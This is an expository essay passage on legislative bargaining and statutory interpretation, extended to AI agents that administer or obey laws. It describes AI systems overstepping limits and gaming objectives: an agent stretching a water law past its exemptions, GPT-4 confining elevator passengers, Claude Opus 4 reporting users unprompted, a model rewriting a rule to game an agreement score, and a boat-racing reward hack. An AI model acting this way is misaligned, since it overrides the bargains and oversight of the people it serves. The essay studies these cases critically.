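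Mario Bergara, Barak Richman and Spiller reanalysed Segal's data in 2003 and found that the Court did adjust to Congress and the president. They built their statistical model on the theory that the Court chooses its favourite policy if Congress would let it stand, and otherwise the nearest policy that Congress would accept.

The results can differ this much because most cases can't separate the two theories. In the pollution example, a court that wants 45 will choose 45 whether or not it looks ahead. Only when a court wants something below 34 or above 60 can its choice show whether it looks ahead, and which courts fall outside that range depends on whom the researcher treats as pivotal. Segal looked for a change in votes across this limited set of cases. Bergara and his colleagues assumed the form the change would take, which makes a small effect easier to detect but makes their result depend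 on that assumption. The evidence is too divided for a lawyer to assume that the Court's reading of a statute reflects what today's Congress wants.

### Why overrides became rarer

Before 1991, scholars assumed that Congress rarely overrode the Supreme Court's readings of statutes. That year, William Eskridge counted more than a hundred overridden decisions between 1967 and 1990. In *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (2014), Christiansen and Eskridge raised the total to 276 for the years through 2011. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 alone overrode as many as twelve decisions. Christiansen and Eskridge called the 1990s a golden age of overrides, followed by a steep fall. *Gridlock in Congress Has Amplified the Power of the Supreme Court* cites their count of 86 overrides in the eight years from 1991.

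Richard Hasen had instead found a steady decline, from an average of 12 overrides per two-year Congress in 1975–1990 to 5.8 in the 1990s and 2.8 after 2000. Counts differ partly because in many overrides Congress merely updates a policy, without claiming that the Court got the law wrong, and researchers must decide which of these to include.

Both sides blame polarisation for the later decline in overrides. According to SCOTUSblog, Christiansen and Eskridge expected a revival because interest groups, agencies and states would press Congress to update ageing laws, while Hasen thought the decline might be permanent. Six years later, The Intercept (2020) still described overrides as a neglected tool.

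A decline in overrides could mean that courts had become more careful or that they had more freedom. If the parties moved apart and the gridlock interval grew to 25–75, the court that wants 20 could settle on 25 instead of 34 without being overridden. Greater freedom is the more plausible explanation if polarisation caused the decline. Disagreement does seem to matter when Congress is able to act. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* found that, from 1946 to 1990, Congress tended to override decisions it disagreed with ideologically.

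Even after a legislature overrides a precedent, courts often go on relying on it, according to Judicature's *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides*.

### Should judges keep the original bargain?

*The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (Landes and Posner 1975) takes the theory that interest groups buy legislation and applies it to the role of judges. Suppose the dairy industry obtains a heavy tax on margarine, and a year later the margarine makers offer Congress more to remove it. Repeal is slow and difficult, but if judges did whatever the current Congress wanted, they could achieve the same effect by refusing to enforce the tax.

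Judges who enforce the original deal make it last, and groups will pay more for a law that lasts. Landes and Posner assumed a 10 per cent interest rate and a 20 per cent chance in each period that judges would nullify the law. A law lasting ten periods or more would then be worth almost three times as much to a group as a law lasting one. They suggested that judges benefit too, because sticking to the original understanding makes decisions predictable, and politicians are less likely to harass courts that people find useful.

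This explains why legislators might want such judges, but it gives the people who buy margarine no reason to want them. The explanation is also incomplete because it ignores collective action problems, as *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains* argues. A judge who departs from an old deal gets the result she likes, while all judges share the damage to the courts' reputation.

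India also provides evidence against the claim that independent courts protect legislative deals. According to *Independent Judiciary and Rent Seeking*, independent courts there blocked transfers of wealth that Parliament had enacted, and Parliament responded by amending the constitution to shield selected laws from review. The case is weaker evidence against the claim that faithful interpretation protects those deals, because the courts were striking laws down rather than interpreting them.

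### Should judges bring old statutes up to date?

Eskridge argued in 1987 that judges should read statutes "dynamically". A clear text should normally prevail. But when the text is unclear and society and the rest of the law have changed a great deal, he thought present circumstances should count for more than what the enacting legislators expected. *Weber* was one of his examples. Congress in 1964 was trying to open jobs to Black workers, and it hadn't foreseen how far the effects of past discrimination would persist after employers stopped discriminating.

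*Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules* (Garrett 2009) explains that defenders of updating say judges do work that a busy legislature has no time for. Critics reply that updating lets judges pass off their own preferences as the popular will. The court that moved the pollution law from 55 to 34 could have claimed to be updating it, and nobody could have refuted this from the result alone. Eskridge can fairly answer that judges who search for original intent have plenty of discretion too. But a judge who claims to know what Congress intended in 1964 must at least find support in a record she can't change.

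### Would the enacting legislature want judges to follow today's?

In *Statutory Default Rules*, Einer Elhauge (2008) proposes a way to update statutes while remaining loyal to the people who passed them. He compares statutes to contracts. If a contract doesn't specify when payment is due, courts hold that the buyer must pay on delivery, because most buyers and sellers would want that rule. He thinks judges should likewise resolve unclear statutes by following legislators' "enactable preferences", meaning whatever the legislative process would have enacted if it had considered the question.

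Elhauge argues that even the enacting legislators would want judges to follow the current legislature. Suppose courts interpret 100 unclear statutes during one Congress, which passed five of them. If judges follow the enacting legislature, members of that Congress influence five of those cases, plus some future ones after they have left office. If judges follow the current legislature, the members influence all 100 while still in office.

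A group that has paid for a lasting margarine tax would want courts to follow the legislature that passed it, and so might the legislators who want the group's support. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, considered the objection that legislators prefer durable laws. In his system, they can still make a law last by writing it clearly. But legislators who needed vague wording to hold a coalition together can't write it clearly.

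Garrett's more basic objection is that without an actual enactment, nobody can say what is currently enactable. The answer depends on legislative rules, committees, parties and which other bills are available to carry the provision, so judges who imagine different conditions will reach different conclusions. The counterfactual test faced the same difficulty, and the gridlock interval makes it worse. Congress would leave a pollution law alone at 55, but it might move one from 20 to 48. What it would enact depends on where the law already is, which is what the court has to decide.

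Elhauge tries to limit guesswork by accepting only official evidence, such as agency decisions and later statutes. His main example of courts already following current preferences was their deference to agencies, but *Loper Bright* has since ended the general rule of deference. He also counts it as evidence when Congress amends a statute but leaves alone an interpretation it knows about. But the interpretation's survival, like that of any law, doesn't prove that a majority approves of it.

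If judges can't establish what the current legislature wants, Elhauge tells them to estimate what the enacting one wanted. The best choice can be the reading least likely to be correct. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the enacting legislature wanted a right-wing reading, 35 per cent a left-wing one and 25 per cent a moderate one. If the moderate reading lies between the other two, one step from each, it will be off by 0.75 steps on average, compared with 0.95 for the right-wing reading and 1.05 for the left-wing one. A judge who wants the smallest average error should therefore choose the moderate reading. But if legislators care only whether she gets it exactly right, she should choose the right-wing one.

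When both legislatures' preferences are unclear, Elhauge thinks judges should sometimes choose a reading because Congress is likely to respond to it. In *Hamdan* (2006), the Supreme Court read federal statutes in favour of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, who had no political influence. Congress soon overrode the decision, making its position clear. Had the Court ruled against the detainees, they would have had little chance of persuading Congress to help them.

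Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Congress wants a harsh reading and a 40 per cent chance that it wants a lenient one. If Congress would correct a mistaken harsh reading only 10 per cent of the time, a court that chooses the harsh reading has a 36 per cent chance of making a lasting mistake. If Congress would correct a mistaken lenient reading 90 per cent of the time, choosing the lenient reading reduces the chance of a lasting mistake to 6 per cent. But if gridlock means that Congress would correct a mistaken lenient reading only 30 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 42 per cent, and the harsh reading is the better choice.

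## What happens if an AI system maximises a statute's stated purpose?

A judge who reads a statute too broadly does so in one case, and a higher court may correct her. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, could apply the same reading to every factory in the country before anyone noticed. The risk is greatest if its developers score it on how well it achieves the goal in the statute's opening clause, because the concessions that won the last few votes are often in other clauses.

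Suppose a legislature is considering a law that could require any cut in water pollution from 0 to 100 per cent. The sponsors want the largest cut they can get. The pivotal member, whose vote they need, likes clean water but also worries about jobs and food prices. She values a cut of x per cent at x − x²/60. Her favourite cut is 30 per cent, which is worth 15 to her. A cut of 60 per cent is worth 0, the same as no law, and she would rather have no law than anything higher. The sponsors propose 60 per cent, and she accepts.

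The purpose stated at the start of the law is "clean water". Large factories, which cause 60 per cent of the pollution, must stop discharging waste. Farms cause 25 per cent and are exempt. Workshops below a size threshold cause 10 per cent, and the law doesn't apply to them. The last 5 per cent leaks from abandoned mines, and the legislature provided no money to clean them up.

An agency then asks an AI agent to administer the law and scores it on clean water. The agent could raise its score by classifying farms as factories, treating neighbouring workshops as one large plant, and spending the inspection budget on the mines:

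| What the agent covers | Cut, and the agent's score | Worth to the pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| Large factories only, as the law requires | 60 | 0 |
| Farms as well | 85 | −35 |
| Small workshops as well | 95 | −55 |
| Abandoned mines as well | 100 | −67 |

The score rises at every step, so it gives the agent no reason to stop. But the pivotal member would have voted against a bill that did what any of the last three rows describes, and without her vote there would have been no cut. She got the exemption, the threshold and the missing budget in return for her vote, and none of them appears in the opening clause. The Supreme Court's remark in *Rodriguez* that no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs applies here.

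Early tests might not reveal the problem. Up to a cut of 30, the agent's score and the pivotal member's satisfaction rise together.

The agent's behaviour could also affect later bills. Suppose the sponsors offer the pivotal member a new law with her favourite cut of 30, but she fears that an agent will stretch it to 100. She gains 15 if the cut stays at 30 and loses 67 if the agent stretches it, so she should vote no if she thinks the chance of stretching is above about 18 per cent.

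### Objectives that leave things out

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, described this kind of problem years ago. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Designers of AI systems face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that flawed objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends this argument to large language models.

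In one of their examples, a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, so it knocks over a vase in its path. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract.

Unlike this contract, in which nobody had mentioned vases, the water law explicitly exempts farms. The agent's objective is incomplete mainly because someone took it from the opening clause and left out the rest of the statute. Giving the agent the whole text would fix that, but it wouldn't fill the gaps that legislators leave in the text, sometimes on purpose.

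Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a result from economics that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks can make the worker neglect the others. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores. For the same reason, the agency might do better to reward clean water only weakly if it can't also measure the burden on farms.

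*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when an incomplete objective does serious harm. In its model, a person cares about several things, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The site's value is the sum of the four amounts, whose squares can total at most 100.

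The best the designers can do is 5 of each, for a total of 20. An agent scored only on revenue and engagement would eventually push those two to about 7.1 each and leave nothing for the others, for a total of about 14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the site's overall value rises and then falls, whichever two things the designers put in the objective.

Their main theorem has two general conditions. First, for any chosen level of value, the possible situations worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, at least one thing missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. An agent that keeps improving its score will then eventually leave the person at or below the chosen level, however low it is. This can happen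 when each further gain in something is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to statutes. In the water example, the pivotal member's loss stops at 67, because nobody can cut pollution by more than 100 per cent. More importantly, the theorem concerns one person with one set of preferences, while legislators' preferences differ, and the law's sponsors would be delighted with a cut of 100 per cent. The agent clearly harms the pivotal member. Whether it harms the legislature as a whole depends on how one combines the members' preferences, and social choice theory gives no agreed way to do that.

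### The couple in the elevator

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, report a conversation in which an AI system took a broad goal too far. In 2024, they gave GPT-4, now an old model, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey people unless this would conflict with the first.

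GPT-4 was asked to imagine that it was operating an elevator. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors. A couple who seemed unaware of this got in and insisted on going to the lobby. Given four possible actions, GPT-4 chose to close the doors and keep the elevator where it was. It acknowledged that this was a kind of imprisonment but considered the virus a greater harm.

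GPT-4 kept the doors closed after eight imaginary hours of shouting, and again after another eight, when one passenger was crying. He and colleagues write that it eventually released the couple, but the transcript they print ends with the doors shut.

The conversation illustrates this behaviour but doesn't measure how often AI systems show it. The elevator scenario was hypothetical, and the list of actions didn't include warning the couple. GPT-4 could also reach its answer from the text alone, since Asimov's first law forbids harm through inaction. Unlike the water law, the first law has no exemption or threshold to show how much protection is too much.

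He and colleagues also tested how five more recent models read rules. The models judged whether chatbot responses complied with 56 principles adapted from those the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Sometimes the researchers told them to follow only the ordinary meaning of the words, or to consider what the rule's designer wanted to achieve. When these two approaches gave opposite verdicts, all five models, on average, leaned towards the purpose-based verdict without instructions. This suggests that a model may put purpose first without being told to. But the models were judging responses, not acting on a goal, and most of them read some rules narrowly.

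There is some evidence about actions too. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities, without being explicitly told to, when it detected something "egregiously immoral". He and his colleagues suggest that vague principles about reducing risks to humanity could encourage such behaviour, but they admit that the cause is hard to establish.

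Their own experiment produced a clearer case of a system improving its score at the expense of the goal. They asked a language model to rewrite rules so that different methods of interpretation would agree on whether a response complied, and told it to preserve each rule's core intent. One rule told an AI system to minimise long-term risks for humanity. The rewritten version required every response to include an original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". It is easy to agree on whether a response contains a song, but nearly all of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had changed substantially. Training the model to do the rewriting usually preserved the meaning better.

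### Enforcing every rule

An AI system can also upset a bargain by applying the text exactly. Suppose the water law had required a cut of 80, but everyone expected inspectors to achieve only three-quarters of it. The pivotal member would have accepted the law, expecting a cut of 60. If an AI system then secures full compliance, the cut is 80, which is worth −27 to her.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, raise this problem for law-following AI, which is designed to refuse illegal orders and to carry out lawful ones without breaking the law. Their example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. If authorities replaced selective enforcement with constant automated monitoring, rules they now rarely enforce could have much harsher effects than legislators intended.

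The change could affect a large number of websites. The computer scientist Karel Kubicek describes an analysis that found potential violations on 94.7 per cent of 29,398 websites using particular kinds of cookie notice, the message asking visitors whether a site may track them. These websites weren't a random sample, and a potential violation isn't necessarily an actual one. But Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues developed a way to check such notices automatically in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, so monitoring on this scale is technically realistic.

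In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators write some laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". They divide enforcement into detecting violations, deciding who is guilty and imposing the penalty. They think a government that automates one stage should preserve human judgement and inefficiency in the others. For example, a city whose cameras catch every driver who runs a red light might have a person decide whom to fine.

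Exact enforcement also requires choices that the text doesn't settle. In April 2013, the same four researchers presented an experiment on speed limits at a conference covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They gave 52 programmers the speed data from one car's hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets, while one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The car had exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the legal speed.

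A legislator who voted for a cut of 80 could object that she never agreed to leniency and had hoped for better inspectors. The inspection budget is better evidence of what the legislature expected, because members voted on it. But a budget limits enforcement only while inspections are expensive. If an AI system can inspect a factory for almost nothing, the same budget will pay for complete enforcement without any change in the law.

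The case for leniency is weaker when a company's own AI agent refuses to break the law. Legislators may expect some factories to escape inspection, but they hardly intend companies to plan on escaping it. O'Keefe and colleagues still doubt that law-following AI should obey every law perfectly, and leave open how strict it should be.

### Loopholes

An AI agent can also follow the rules while defeating their purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game, using points as the reward. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that earned points, and it never finished the race.

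Suppose the owners of large factories tell their agents to cut costs without breaking the water law. The agents split each factory into several small companies, each below the size threshold for workshops. If factories responsible for half of the regulated pollution do this, the required cut falls from 60 to 30. The pivotal member might be pleased, since her preferred cut is 30, but the sponsors get only half the cut they bargained for.

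An agent that cared only about clean water would refuse to split the factory, but it would also ignore the exemption for farms. Both the exemption and the split leave more pollution in the water, but the legislature agreed to exempt farms and probably never agreed to let large factories pose as workshops. The agent can see from the text that farms are exempt. It can be less certain about the split, because a member may have insisted on the threshold knowing that factories in her district could get around it. How much weight the agent should give to purpose in such a case depends on its method of interpretation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of method among the decisions an agent's designers have to make.

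### Can one safeguard prevent both failures?

Explicit limits would stop the agency's agent. Its instructions could forbid it to regulate farms or small workshops, or to spend money on the mines. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter limit, under which the agent must leave unchanged everything its objective omits. Any increase in its score then benefits the person it serves, but they acknowledge that such a limit is hard to apply when nobody can list everything that matters. The stricter limit would also make the water law unworkable, because factories can't treat their waste without spending money.

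Explicit limits wouldn't stop the factory owners' agents, which already obey them. The legislature could ban owners from splitting factories to avoid the law, but it would have to foresee each new trick.

Making the agency's agent uncertain about its goal might help, but an uncertain agent that acts on its own estimate may still replace the legislature's bargain with one of its own. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the view that only clean water matters, so that a cut of x is worth x, and probability 1 − p to the pivotal member's valuation. The expected value is x − (1 − p)x²/60, which is highest at x = 30/(1 − p). If p is 50 per cent, the agent chooses 60, which happens to be what the law requires. If p is 70 per cent, it chooses 100. If p is zero, it stops at 30 and lets factories avoid half of the cut the law requires.

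Another benefit of uncertainty, according to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, is that an agent unsure of its objective has a reason to value human input. But the legislature can answer only by passing another law, so in practice the agent would have to ask an official or a court.

Human review could catch both failures. The agency's agent would need approval before treating a farm as a factory, and a factory owner's agent would need it before splitting the business. More generally, an agent could refer a case to a human reviewer whenever the statute's text and purpose seem to conflict. The reviewer can't simply be the person the agent works for, because an official judged on clean water might approve the first request and a factory owner would probably approve the second.

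Review also has to happen in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep benefiting from an agent with an incomplete objective by regularly updating the objective to include whatever currently matters most to her. This works until the next most important thing matters just as much. They assume that whenever the agent sacrifices something valuable, it puts the resources towards its objective, and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. In the elevator, GPT-4 suggested contacting the building's management only after the couple had been trapped for sixteen hours.

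## How should an AI system that must obey the law read statutes?

Suppose the water law exempts "farms" without defining the word. A company that raises trout tells its AI agent to empty the waste tanks into a river. The discharge is illegal if a fish farm doesn't count as a "farm", so an agent that must obey the law has to interpret the exemption before it can act.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for law-following agents by contrasting them with "AI henchmen", which serve their employer just as loyally but break the law when this helps and seems worth the risk. A henchman would still avoid many crimes, because a fine or a scandal would hurt its employer. But it would commit a crime that helped its employer if it expected nobody to notice.

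O'Keefe and his colleagues think AI systems can now work from the ordinary language of statutes, look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. Earlier scholars often imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and his colleagues care most about core parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and about agents that do government work. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of being sued deters them less, and an AI agent doesn't fear prison or disgrace. Before a government could use an agent, someone would have to show that it follows the law.

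Kolt and colleagues describe a broader field called legal alignment. It includes designing AI systems to comply with the law and using lawyers' methods to interpret other kinds of rules. In one of their examples, an AI system has been instructed to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts. The system could look at how similar cases were decided and consider the purpose of the instruction.

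More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI (LFAI) at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues ask, "Should an LFAI be a textualist or a purposivist?" They list textualism and purposivism among the methods a designer could choose, without recommending either.

### Where does a statute get its authority?

The workshop proceedings give several reasons for an AI system to follow the law instead of moral principles chosen by its developer. The law comes from a small set of recognised sources, it is usually more precise than morality, and courts can settle disputes about it. Above all, democratically enacted laws are a more legitimate constraint than principles nobody voted for. Kolt and colleagues add that companies often write their systems' rules with little public input or scrutiny.

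The sceptical argument makes this legitimacy harder to explain. If a statute's authority comes from the will of the majority, it is unclear why an agent should apply the uncapped farm bill when most members preferred a capped one. But most members also preferred no bill to the capped one. When majority preferences cycle like this, no result would have authority on this view.

The alternative is to base the law's authority on fair procedure. A statute has authority because elected legislators voted on it under known rules, the result is public, and anyone who dislikes it can campaign for its repeal. A provision can then bind people even if most legislators would have preferred something else. Kolt and colleagues lean toward this view when they trace the law's authority to broad support for "the mechanisms that create and enforce law".

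But the procedure may not have been very fair. The section on senators' phone records did not go through a committee, and the House had no chance to vote on removing it before the bill passed. The section meets a standard of fairness that requires only the official steps, but probably not one that requires a real opportunity to consider alternatives. Kolt and colleagues also describe legal rules as society's best attempt to resolve disagreements, but that description is hard to apply to a clause that House members accepted to end a shutdown.

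Kolt and colleagues don't discuss voting cycles or agenda control, but they answer some related objections. They respond to the complaint that law is ambiguous and contested by arguing that any rules in ordinary language have this problem, including the ones companies write. They are less certain about laws that reflect inequalities of power. They argue that an AI system clearly shouldn't comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but they leave open what it should do about a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. They also worry that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

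The proponents' comparison with company rules also weakens the sceptic's case. A provision shaped by a committee chair still had to pass a public vote, whereas a company can change its rules without asking anyone outside. An agent that ignored provisions with a suspicious history would also be using a power that nobody had voted to give it. Fair procedure is therefore the better basis for the legitimacy claim, even though real procedures are often less fair than the ideal. But if the claim rests on procedure, proponents can't assume that a law-following agent is carrying out the will of the majority.

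Legislative procedure also gives authority only to what the legislature passes through it. Australia's parliament has told judges to consider purpose, but Congress has not enacted a general rule choosing between textualism and purposivism. If a developer makes that choice for an AI agent, the choice may decide thousands of cases without having the legitimacy of the statutes being interpreted.

### Is a fish farm a farm?

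The trout company's agent could use any of these methods:

| Method | What the agent does | What it assumes about collective intent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the purpose | Refuses, if the purpose is clean water | The legislature had a goal that also governs the exemption | It may undo a concession that won votes |
| Keep to the text | Empties the tanks, if "farms" ordinarily includes fish farms | The legislature decided to enact these words | The words may fit both readings |
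| Predict what a court would hold | Follows the likelier ruling | Whatever the court assumes | Courts may disagree or never have faced the question |
| Act only where plausible readings agree | Refuses | Nothing | It favours doing nothing |
| Ask a human | Waits for an answer | Whatever the human assumes | The answer may be slow, biased or wrong |

An agent that serves the statute's purpose must first decide which purpose counts. The law as a whole is meant to clean up the water, but the exemption may be meant to keep food cheap, in which case it would cover trout. If the exemption was added to win the pivotal member's vote, the agent can't infer its scope from the law's general goal. Kolt and colleagues also doubt that current AI systems can reason from general principles well enough to use purposivist methods effectively.

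Keeping to the text avoids guessing about the bargain, but here the text leaves the question open. Keeping to the text may also let a factory owner's agent split the business into small workshops to escape the law. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter. One possibility they mention is the "internal point of view", legal philosophers' term for accepting the law as a standard for one's conduct and not just as a source of penalties to avoid.

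The workshop proceedings suggest that an agent might predict what a court would do, and the difference also matters there. A henchman would estimate the chance that its employer will be caught and punished, whereas a law-following agent should estimate what a court would hold if it heard the case, even if nobody is likely to sue.

Prediction works best when there are many similar rulings, though even these can leave a lot of doubt. When federal courts disagreed about whether the Civil Rights Act of 1991 covered earlier cases, an agent that counted the early rulings would have estimated a 58 per cent chance that it didn't. Its designers would still have to decide whether 58 per cent was enough to act on. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risk, but they don't say how much. A reasonable limit would depend on how much damage a wrong prediction would do. If the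 waste would kill everything in the river, even a 90 per cent chance that the exemption applies might be too low.

If every agent followed the same prediction, there could also be fewer lawsuits to test it. Companies whose agents refused to empty their tanks would have nothing to defend in court, although some might sue to establish that they were exempt.

If an AI agent acts only where plausible readings of a statute agree, the result depends on whom it works for. The company's agent won't empty the tanks, because under one plausible reading the exemption doesn't cover this. The environmental agency's agent won't fine a company that has already emptied its tanks, because under another plausible reading the exemption does cover it.

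Doing nothing can also be unsafe. In an example from the workshop proceedings, an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and endangers the soldiers who rely on it.

Asking a human what an instruction means is easier when that human wrote it. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law sometimes requires someone acting for another person to ask that person for clarification. But the trout company can't clarify a statute it didn't write, and the legislature won't answer questions from agents. A lawyer can only offer another prediction. An official can explain how the agency reads the exemption, but a court may disagree. An agent would also be much less useful if it had to consult a lawyer about every legal question, as noted in the workshop proceedings.

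These methods work better together. An agent could act when every plausible reading allows the action, predict a court's answer when the readings conflict, and ask a human when the prediction is uncertain or a mistake would do lasting damage. In easy cases, this requires no theory of collective intent. But someone still has to decide which readings are plausible, and a textualist and a purposivist may disagree.

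### Do AI systems agree about what a rule requires?

He and colleagues also measured how much their five models disagreed about whether a chatbot's response complied with a rule. The rules were principles for AI systems, not statutes, and the responses came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

He and colleagues measured disagreement using entropy. When five models each answer yes or no, entropy is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

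Models often disagreed when they had no instructions on how to interpret the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in 94 per cent of conversations for a rule requiring responses to recognise a right to equality and protection from discrimination, and in 21 per cent for a rule requiring respect for freedom of thought, expression and religion.

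He and colleagues then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. They gave all five models the same interpretive instruction, chosen from a set of twelve. Besides the instructions to follow the text or serve the purpose, the set included ten based on narrower canons from Scalia and Garner's book, such as giving every word some effect. The table shows the average entropy:

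| Rule, in short | No instruction | Follow the text | Serve the purpose | Lowest with any instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Want only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Be cautious | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

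Giving the models the same instruction usually reduced disagreement, but a lot remained. The textualist instruction produced more agreement than the purposivist one on two rules and less on the other three, so a designer can't choose between them on consistency alone. Leaving the choice to the model isn't neutral, because models have leanings of their own.

When He and colleagues rewrote rules, they had a single model judge each response under all twelve instructions and measured how often its answers differed. They trained a smaller model to do the rewriting, rewarding it for reducing disagreement and penalising it for changing too much of the wording. Before this training, the smaller model had turned one rule into a demand for songs. For that rule, the best rewrite cut the average entropy from 0.34 to 0.02.

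Another original rule required each response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewritten rule only forbade promoting or condoning them, and the entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the rewrite had kept the meaning. But a response explaining how to bake bread complies with the new rule and breaks the old one if the old one is read literally, because it does nothing to oppose torture. Some of the extra agreement may therefore have come from the new rule requiring less.

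Legislators may have fought over how strong a duty a statute should impose. A law requiring farms to protect rivers demands more than one forbidding farms to damage them. If an AI system replaced the stronger duty with the weaker one to make the law easier to apply, the bloc that had insisted on the stronger one would object.

Consistent judgments can also be wrong. A panel that answered "no" to every question would agree perfectly, and models trained on similar data could share the same mistake. The experiment had no set of correct answers to compare the models' answers with, and He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that judgments match what the rule's author intended. When human judges disagree about fish farms, a higher court has a reason to step in, but if every agent misreads the exemption in the same way, their agreement may hide the mistake.

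### Can a good lawyer be a bad interpreter?

AI systems have become much better at legal tasks. According to the workshop proceedings, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tests.

These results make it more plausible that an agent could find and understand the water law, but they don't show that it would obey the law while trying to save a company money. Kolt and colleagues point out that few tests measure this. They suggest giving agents ordinary work, such as producing an advertisement, and checking whether the result is fraudulent.

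Exams are also a poor guide to how an AI system handles contested questions. A benchmark needs correct answers, but lawyers may not agree on one for the fish farm. Some exam questions may also have appeared in the system's training data. Judicial opinions are an imperfect source of examples because they often leave out part of the reasoning that led to the decision.

Researchers can instead compare an AI system's judgments with people's. The workshop proceedings describe a study of judgments about whether someone was negligent for failing to take a precaution. Both human jurors and language models gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, which most scholars think should matter more. This similarity is useful when the law depends on what people consider reasonable, and it might help an agent find the ordinary meaning of "farm". But it can't show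 what the pivotal member received in return for her vote.

### When the authors can still answer

AI developers also write rules for their own systems, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Kolt and colleagues found that Claude's original constitution contained values that could conflict and gave little guidance on resolving the conflicts, a problem the revised version is meant to correct. The Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command" and requires systems to comply with applicable laws. But it gives only a few short examples of how to apply a principle such as upholding fairness, so systems still have to interpret such principles.

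The developers who write a company's rules for an AI system can usually say what they meant, unlike the Congress that passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They can discuss a difficult case, publish an explanation and change the wording within weeks. That makes intent a more useful guide to a company's rules than to an old statute. But the system may have to act before anyone answers, and the company's answer may reflect what it wants now rather than what the developers meant when they wrote the rule.

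Developers could also keep better records. He and colleagues note that the usual process for writing these principles produces nothing like the legislative history that judges consult. A note explaining why a rule contains an exception would help a system avoid interpreting the rule in a way that gives the exception no effect. The company can formally adopt the note along with the rule, so the textualist objection that nobody enacted the committee report wouldn't apply.

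Asking the authors is harder when there are many of them. In one project that He and colleagues describe, Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for an AI system. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. One statement proposed that AI should always be "intensely honest", and another that it should always take people's feelings into account. The organisers kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within different groups of participants and filtered out many of the contradictions, but some conflicts remained. If a system asked the participants whether to tell a user an unwelcome truth, they, like Congress, might have no single answer.
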